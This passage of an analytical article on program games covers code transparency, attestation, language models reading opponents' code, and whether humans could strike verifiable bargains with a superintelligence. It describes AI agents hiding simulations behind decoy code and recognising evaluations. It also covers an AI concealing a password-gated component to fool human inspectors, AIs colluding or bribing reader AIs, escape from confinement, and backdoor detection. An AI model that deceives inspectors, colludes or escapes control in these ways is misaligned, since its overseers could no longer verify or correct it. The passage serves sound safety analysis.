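Step 4 applies to each player separately, which matters for the weaker party, A. If only B's owner has undetectable deviations, B must still play a best reply, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is D. A's owner then does best by defecting too. Even if B reads A perfectly, this doesn't help, because A still can't detect B's deviations. A stronger party that wants to cooperate therefore has to let the weaker party see more of its program.

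A doesn't need to understand every program B's owner might submit. The condition requires every program to have look-alikes that take each action, so it fails if even one program can't be mistaken for any other. Suppose both sides can recognise one short published program but can't tell any others apart. If that program, like CliqueBot, cooperates only with its own copy, two copies still form a cooperative equilibrium.

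Testing is a common form of partial reading. If A can only run B on a set of test inputs, B's owner can change what B does on every other input without A noticing. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter opportunism only if B can't tell the real game from a test, and they connect this with AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

### Displayed code and running code

An owner who can display one program and run another can also deviate undetectably. The theorem covers this case if a submission consists of both the displayed text and the running code, and A sees only the text. Whatever the text, the owner can run a program that cooperates or one that defects, so A could understand every line and still learn nothing about B's action. If the text showed a program that cooperates with FairBot, a FairBot that trusted it would cooperate, and an owner actually running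 DefectBot would get a payoff of 3.

A therefore needs attestation, which is evidence, for example from a tamper-resistant chip or an outside inspector, about what a machine is running. It would have to establish that:

- the machine runs the displayed program, including every file and library the program uses, and nobody replaces it before the game ends;
- the program receives A's real code as its input;
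- the program's output is the action B's owner actually takes.

The last condition is easy to overlook, but an owner could run the displayed program faithfully, see it return C, and defect anyway. A proof from B's owner that the displayed program returns C establishes none of the three conditions. A referee who collected both programs, ran them and carried out their actions would ensure all three, and the basic program game in effect assumes such a referee. A must also be able to trust the source of the evidence, which is hard if B's owner might be able to forge a chip's signature.

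Imperfect attestation can still deter cheating. Suppose it exposes a swapped program with probability v, in time for A to defect. Swapping earns B's owner an expected v × 1 + (1 − v) × 3 = 3 − 2v, compared with 2 for honesty, so honesty is at least as good once v reaches 1/2. If B's owner swaps the program anyway, A's owner has an expected payoff of only v.

### How much transparency cooperation needed in simulations

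Duclaux and colleagues tested partial transparency on eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, CUPOD and four programs that run their opponent against simpler ones. Of these four, TitForTatBot copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot, and OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

A's belief gives more weight to programs that resemble the true one. Under the behavioural signal, two programs count as similar if they act alike against most of the eight programs. Under the syntactic signal, they count as similar if a few edits turn the structure of one's source code into the other's. A temperature setting controls how spread out the belief is.

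As an illustration, the published outcomes imply the following belief when the opponent is FairBot, the signal is behavioural and the temperature is 1.

| Program | Opponents it treats differently from FairBot | Probability | Does FairBot cooperate with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 0 | 67% | Yes |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 9% | Yes |
| OBot | 2 | 9% | No |
| CUPOD | 2 | 9% | No |
| DefectBot | 3 | 3% | No |
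| EBot | 4 | 1% | No |
| CooperateBot | 5 | 0.5% | Yes |
| DBot | 5 | 0.5% | No |

The programs that FairBot cooperates with have a total probability of about 77 per cent. Two FairBots therefore cooperate at a caution of 0.7 and defect at 0.8. Two TitForTatBots still cooperate at 0.8, because the programs that TitForTatBot cooperates with have a total probability of 86 per cent.

To compare the two signals, Duclaux and colleagues define a signal's transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that it removes. Transparency is 0 if the signal is uninformative and 1 if it identifies the opponent. They calculated the equilibria and simulated evolving populations of the eight programs for every combination of 101 levels of transparency and nine of caution. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

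| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at the threshold was abrupt. With the behavioural signal and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. A transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as an even choice among three programs. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, which leaves about as much uncertainty as an even choice among six programs.

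Below the threshold, populations settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of the behavioural signal. In those ranges they kept cycling, and mutual cooperation occurred about 20 per cent of the time. Above the threshold, mutual defection remained an equilibrium, although no simulated population ended up at it.

These thresholds show when some cooperative equilibrium exists among the eight programs, but two FairBots can still defect above them. In the temperature example, transparency is about 0.54, above the threshold for a caution of 0.8, yet two FairBots defect at that caution. The results also assume that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the budget. If they do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at high caution it also appears at some lower levels of transparency and not others, so there is no single threshold. None of the eight programs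 is written to resemble FairBot and defect.

In the simulations, both players had the same transparency map and proof budget, so the results don't show what happens when A reads B's code badly and B reads A's well. The one-sided version of the theorem settles only the extreme case in which B's owner has undetectable deviations.

### Language models as readers

A language model can read ordinary code and guess what it will do, without a list of possible programs or a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how often such guesses are right. They asked models whether each of 239 Python programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then removed the comments and class names, and in a harder version replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

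| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, answering at once | 56.4% | 58.1% | 43.6% |

The best models were almost as accurate without the names, so they were following the logic of the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

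Suppose the weaker party, A, cooperates whenever its reader predicts that B will cooperate, and the reader is wrong with probability e about cooperators and defectors alike. B's owner expects 2(1 − e) from cooperating and 1 + 2e from defecting, so cooperating is the better choice if e is below 1/4. With an error rate of 12 per cent, close to o4-mini's, the owner expects 1.76 from cooperating and 1.24 from defecting. With the small Qwen model's 34 per cent error rate on renamed code, the owner expects about 1.31 from cooperating and 1.69 from defecting.

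The calculation treats errors as random, but B's owner can search for them. If the owner has a copy of A's reader, it can try one defecting program after another until the reader misjudges one, then submit that program and collect 3. The test programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a model. The test question was also narrower than the one A faces. PrudentBot, for example, would count as uncooperative in the test because it defects against an unconditional cooperator, although it can cooperate with FairBot.

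### The programs that language models wrote

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had two copies of the open-weight model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both agents saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one, which could read the opponent's current code during play. The games were a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a small grid. Each coin earns the player who takes it one point, but if it is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped.

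The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. According to GPT-4o, which classified the programs, the deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only type to use feints regularly. But they didn't earn much more than their opponents. In simulated populations, agents that simply maximised their score took over in the Coin Game, while both the cooperative and deceptive types were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

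One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always followed a greedy rule. It wrote a plan to simulate the opponent's next move and hide the simulation behind a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule. The finished program simulated the opponent but had no decoy. Only bland function names disguised the simulation, so a reader that traced the logic could have found it, though a more careful deceiver would be harder to catch.

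Programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and relied more on past play later, which a player in a one-shot game cannot do. Past play also complicates another of their experiments, in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs designed to cooperate with similar code. The two programs in each pair came from separate runs without coordination, and they cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves over 20 rounds. But they could also see the history of play, and the instructions suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so it's unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code.

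In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used o4-mini to write a best reply to another agent's code and improve it through trial games and error messages. In three small games with identical payoffs for both players, the agents quickly found the best joint outcome. Their performance was unstable in a harder task, collecting food together on a grid. Neither agent could gain by misleading the other in any of these tasks, so the results don't show how well the method works against a hostile program.

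In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), strategies are prose documents, and a language model decides what each one implies. After the model reads both documents, one player either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. The strategy Mirror shares exactly when the other player would share with it. When Mirror plays a copy of itself, its text is consistent with both sharing and keeping everything, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing. FairBot is circular in the same way, but Löb's theorem determines its choice, whereas Glass attributes Mirror's cooperation to the model that interprets it.

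Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. This agreement is reassuring for players who use different readers, but each tournament used a single model as the reader for both players. With different readers, A would lose if its reader resolved the circularity in favour of sharing and B's resolved it in favour of taking.

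### Stronger and weaker readers

The experiment closest to the unequal case tested competition rather than cooperation. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had five models of varying strength write programs to beat 20 fixed opponents in four games. The models worked from the rules alone, from a reconstruction of the opponent's code, or from the true source code. Every model won most often with the true code and least often with the rules alone, and models that did badly without code gained the most from it. Strong models found good strategies through play even without the code. Access to code may therefore help a weaker party more, at least when the opponent doesn't read the other party's code and respond to it.

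Keeping code secret also protects the two agents unequally. Rahmani and colleagues had twelve models reconstruct hidden programs from their behaviour. The best model closed 72 per cent of the gap between a simple starting program and the target's behaviour, and the weakest closed 34 per cent. The stronger agent, B, may therefore learn a good deal about A from its behaviour even if A discloses nothing, while A learns much less about B.

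None of these experiments has a weak and a strong model read each other's code and then decide whether to cooperate. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) covers unequal power among language-model agents and finds that a dominant agent reduced groups' survival rate by 64.9 per cent on average. But those agents didn't read code, and each group ran on a single model.

The experiments also don't test proof. An accuracy of 88 per cent is an average over a particular set of programs, whereas a valid proof covers the program at hand, whoever wrote it. Lin and colleagues present reading by a language model as a relaxation of formal proof, but this relaxation gives up FairBot's guarantee. A weaker party can keep the guarantee by using the model only to suggest a proof, then checking that proof as it would a certificate from B's owner. A misreading can then, at most, make A miss a chance to cooperate.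 This still requires B's complete and authentic code, and a proof short enough for A to check.

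## Whether humans could make such agreements with a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. Its computing power alone doesn't rule out an agreement with humans, since a FairBot can verify that another FairBot with a vastly larger computing budget will cooperate. The case against such agreements is instead that humans couldn't read a superintelligence's code well enough to know what it would do, and that the superintelligence would take advantage of this.

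### Agreements that leave humans out

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 34, Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences can make agreements among themselves that humans can't join, for example because "humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences". He imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity, and expects them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

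The item gives no further argument, but its defenders have described how this could happen:

1. Each AI commits itself not to attack any agent that can inspect its code and confirm the commitment, provided that the agent has verifiably made the same commitment.
2. The other AIs meet both conditions. Humans can't confirm the commitment, and they have no source code of their own with which to prove a matching one.
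3. When the AIs become able to kill all humans, the commitment protects the AIs but not the humans.

A selfish AI has a reason to require that its partners be able to inspect its code, because it gains by exploiting agents that cooperate without checking, as PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot.

If AI develops slowly, AIs may spend years living under human laws first. A legal order is hard to leave, because anyone who breaks it alone faces punishment from everyone else. The defenders of item 34 answer that AIs could agree on new rules and abandon the old ones together, and that reading each other's code would make this easier.

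Yudkowsky claims that humanity isn't on course to solve the problems on the list in time, not that any of them is impossible in principle. On this reading, item 34 is compatible with the theorems on FairBot. A small proof search could verify a superintelligence that made the decision using a short published rule, but not one that used a neural network with a trillion parameters.

### Soares's argument about releasing an AI

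Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made a more detailed argument in 2022. Suppose humans have built an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a stand-in for any goal that humans don't share. The AI runs on an isolated computer, and humans decide whether to release it. This seems to give them bargaining power, because the AI gets no paperclips unless it gets out. They could offer to release it in return for half of the resources it will later control.

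The humans have to act first. By the time the AI decides whether to keep its promise, they can no longer stop it, and keeping the promise means giving up half of everything. Soares argues that the AI would keep the promise only if the humans' earlier decision depended on whether it would. Such an AI cooperates when that brings it more paperclips, not out of friendliness.

If the humans understand the code only vaguely, their decision to release the AI doesn't depend on whether it will actually share. Suppose they judge that there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI will share the resources equally with them, and that otherwise it will take everything. They then expect a quarter of the resources on average, which may be more than they expect from the next AI that somebody builds, so they release it. But they would also have released an AI that looked the same and planned to take everything.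 The AI can therefore get twice as much by planning to take everything, without reducing its chance of release.

### How accurate the reading has to be

A small model makes this condition exact. The model is only an illustration, and Soares doesn't use it. Let t be the probability that the humans release the AI if it will share half the resources, and f the probability that they release it if it will take all of them. The AI values resources in proportion to their amount and gets nothing if it stays confined.

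An AI that will share expects to get t × 1/2, where t is the true-acceptance rate, and an AI that will take everything expects to get f × 1, where f is the false-acceptance rate. Sharing is better for the AI only if f is less than half of t.

| | Careful reading | Vague reading |
|---|---|---|
| Humans release an AI that will share (t) | 80% | 70% |
| Humans release an AI that will take all (f) | 10% | 50% |
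| AI's expected share if it will share | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| AI's expected share if it will take all | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The AI's better plan | Share | Take all |
| Humans' expected share | 0.40 | 0 |

The vague reading is better than guessing, since it stops half of the treacherous AIs but only 30 per cent of the honest ones. The humans still get nothing from it, because the AI does better by being treacherous.

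Humans with poor judgement could compensate by being stricter about which AIs they release. If they release only 20 per cent of honest AIs and 5 per cent of treacherous ones, sharing earns the AI 0.10 and taking everything earns 0.05. They could also ask for a smaller share. If they ask for a share s, sharing is better for the AI when t(1 − s) is greater than f. With the vague reading in the table, this holds for any share below about 29 per cent.

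The harder problem is that f is the acceptance rate of the treacherous version this particular AI would choose to show, not an average over all treacherous AIs. Suppose the humans reject 99 out of 100 treacherous designs. An AI that can find the remaining one has an f close to 1, while sharing half can never earn it more than 0.5. If a treacherous version looks exactly like the honest one, as with an undetectable deviation, t equals f and the AI has no reason to share anything.

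Soares describes how an AI could deceive humans without losing more capable trading partners. Its program could include an obscure component that makes it cooperate only with agents able to find a password hidden in that component. Another superintelligence would find the password and trade with it. Humans would see a mostly understandable program with a few unclear parts, release the AI and get nothing in return.

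Competition between AI developers makes the condition stricter still. Suppose that if the first AI stays confined, another laboratory will release a second AI with different goals. The first AI might reach an understanding with the second, which would give it a fraction r of the resources for having made way. Staying confined is then worth r instead of nothing, and sharing pays only if

t/2 + (1 − t)r > f + (1 − f)r.

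If r is 1/4, f has to be less than a third of t. If r is 1/2 or more, even a perfect reading fails, because the first AI does at least as well by staying confined as by accepting half. The second AI might well offer that much, since it would never exist without the deal.

The model also assumes that the humans control the release and that the AI can't manipulate them or break out. Soares doubts both assumptions and expects the plan to fail there first.

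### Whether a good enough reader would need the agreement

Even if humans could tell that the AI would keep its word, they would also need to know what it had promised. "Half the resources for what humans value" has to correspond to some concept in the AI's reasoning, and the humans would have to check that it is the right one. Soares concludes that anyone who could do all this could probably build an AI that helped humans without any bargain.

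Soares also suggests that such readers could demand better terms. They could keep the paperclip AI in storage unless it designed a second AI whose code they could verify, and which would use 99.9 per cent of the resources for humans and 0.1 per cent for paperclips. If it refused, they could build a different AI and try again. A commenter objected that the AIs humans might build could all follow a policy of rejecting lopsided offers, in which case trying again wouldn't help. This objection affects which terms humans could get, but they would need the same ability to read code whatever the terms.

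### Sending a small program to negotiate

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory, has proposed a way to make such agreements without having to understand the superintelligence. Each party writes a small program to negotiate on its behalf, and these programs read each other's code in a closed arena that outputs only their verdict. Both parties have a reason to submit programs that are easy to analyse. Humans can take part even though their brains have no source code to submit.

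This removes the problem of length. The superintelligence's negotiator could be a 500-symbol FairBot, and the theorems about program games would apply to it. But they would apply only to the negotiator, so something would still have to bind the superintelligence to the result. Nesov considers this the main issue with the proposal, and argues only that negotiation would work if the parties could expect each other to respect the result.

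One critic replied that an AI would submit a convincing negotiator and ignore the verdict later. The acceptance-rate model supports this objection. An AI that will keep the agreement and one that will break it can submit the same negotiator, so t equals f and breaking the agreement always leaves the AI better off.

The verdict would bind the parties if they first handed over whatever was at stake to a system that enforces the verdict. This could work for money, data or computing time. It is much harder for resources that a superintelligence might acquire in the years after its release, because the enforcing system would have to remain stronger than the superintelligence.

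That system would also have to punish violations, not just reverse them. Suppose it has probability v of catching an AI that breaks the agreement. If being caught only means going back to the agreed half, the AI's expected share from breaking the agreement is v/2 + (1 − v), which is more than 1/2 unless the system always catches it. If being caught means losing everything, the expected share is 1 − v, so the AI does better by keeping the agreement when v is above 1/2.

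Another suggestion is to use timing to establish which program a distant computer is running. Alice sends Carol a program that takes 10 seconds on a known chip and then produces a secret code. If the code arrives after 10.5 seconds, and the fastest known simulation of the chip would need 20, Carol probably ran the program on the real chip. Like other attestation, though, the test doesn't show that Carol will obey the program's output. To use it on a superintelligence, humans would also have to know how fast the superintelligence could simulate the chip, which is hard to judge because it may have invented faster methods.

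Humans don't have to predict what the AI will do later if it delivers its side of the bargain while still confined. For example, they might ask for a new drug and test it before giving anything in return. This only works for things they can check, and Yudkowsky argues that no output humans could fully check would be powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AIs.

### Proofs supplied by the AI

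A superintelligence could also write a proof that it will cooperate, which humans would then check. A correct proof checker would protect them however intelligent the AI is, but if the checker has a flaw, a powerful search may well find it.

Soares warns that every argument the humans read gives the AI another opportunity to mislead them. They would be safer ignoring its explanations, however persuasive, and using a machine that accepts only formal proofs, up to a fixed length, of a sentence they wrote themselves.

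Writing the exact claim to be proved is the difficult part. "The AI will use half of its resources as humans would want" lacks the exact meaning that "B returns C" has in a program game. The humans would have to define resources and human wants in a formal language, state assumptions about the physical world, and cover any successors that the AI might build. Using an interactive proof would still require an exact claim.

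Under Rice's theorem, no method can determine from the code of every possible program how that program behaves. But humans don't have to accept every possible program. They can insist on a design that makes the program's behavior easy to prove, such as a short program that controls a payment. Proofs therefore suit narrow agreements better than a promise about how a superintelligence will behave for the rest of its existence.

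### AI systems as readers

Humans might ask another AI to read the superintelligence's code, but Yudkowsky argues in item 35 that the two AIs could make a deal with each other. In his example, one AI secretly wants staples and designs tiny machines, and another secretly wants paperclips and checks the designs. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its design, and the checker approves once it has verified this commitment.

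A serious objection to having another AI read a superintelligence's source code for humans is that the superintelligence could bribe the reader. A reader that can verify "this AI will share with humans" can probably also verify "this AI will share with me", so it would know whether to trust the offer. Adding more readers helps only if they can't join the deal. If a reader only suggested proofs and a simple program checked them, humans wouldn't have to trust the reader.

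Humans could also train a narrow reader that is too limited to make deals. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions about other networks from their weights. They tested whether it could detect backdoors, which are hidden rules that change a network's output when a certain signal appears. It flagged 94 per cent of the backdoored networks and 20 per cent of the normal ones.

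If humans released whatever this reader passed, t would be 0.80 and f would be 0.06. An AI would then earn 0.40 by sharing and 0.06 by taking everything, so the reader easily meets the model's condition. But the networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and none could study the reader and disguise itself accordingly. The reader was also less accurate when the backdoor worked through a different part of the network. It gave a backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a normal one in 74 per cent of pairs, compared with about 93 per cent for the original type of backdoor.

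A more gradual plan is to have each trusted AI inspect a slightly stronger successor, so that no inspector has to judge an AI far more capable than itself. Errors can accumulate, however. If each inspection has a 2 per cent chance of passing a treacherous successor, the chance that at least one gets through in 20 inspections is about 33 per cent. Yudkowsky also expects some abilities to appear suddenly, which would make some steps much larger than planned.

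### What researchers can learn from a network's weights

Researchers can't yet use a large model's weights to predict what it will do in a new situation, and even very small networks are hard to understand. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks. The largest network that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they have tried and failed to understand one with 432. Language models can now read somewhat larger networks, but not in depth. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified, in all six attempts, which of two models with 270 million parameters had learned to flatter its users. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could tell from the weights of two models with 190 million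 parameters which one had been trained on tampered data. Astra was right in all ten runs when the tampered data appeared throughout training and in seven of ten when it appeared only at the end, but it never worked out what the tampering made the model do. The paper concludes that reading weights is "not yet a way to tell what a trained model will do". Anthropic has methods that translate the internal states of its large models into plain language, which helps researchers detect dishonest reasoning, but these methods describe a model while it runs and don't predict its later choices. A network's builder may also be able to hide behaviour from any practical inspection.

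### Smaller shares and other reasons to spare humans

Some of Soares's critics accept the argument about half the universe but think it proves less than it seems to, because humans could survive on a tiny fraction of the resources. If humans asked for one millionth and released an honest AI 70 per cent of the time, an AI would do better by sharing as long as they released a treacherous one less than 69.99993 per cent of the time. Humans might manage that even if they could barely tell the two apart by reading their code.

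Soares replies that the AI could work out whether the humans had noticed anything relevant. A single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, so the AI would refuse to give one up only if it were almost certain that its plan had made no difference to the humans' decision. Being that certain would take about as much evidence as correctly guessing 80 coin tosses in a row. Soares thinks that a superintelligence could get that evidence by studying how the humans had inspected it and seeing that they had looked in the wrong place. This is plausible if the humans never examined the part of the code that makes the decision, but less so if they examined it and partly understood it.

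Other critics suggest that the AI might spare humans as part of a trade with alien civilisations, or with human civilisations in other branches of the universe that built their AI safely. Soares accepts that aliens might buy stored scans of human brains from the AI, but points out that humans would then owe their survival to the aliens' compassion and not to any agreement between humans and the AI.

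The critics' main objection is that training might leave an AI with a slight concern for the humans who already exist, and that it might then spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on them. This would require no agreement and nobody would have to read the AI's code, so the argument about acceptance rates doesn't apply. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about humans is about as hard as the whole problem of making AI safe. The critics consider a very weak concern fairly likely, but one of them warns that such an AI might still kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict with humanity or in a race against other AIs.
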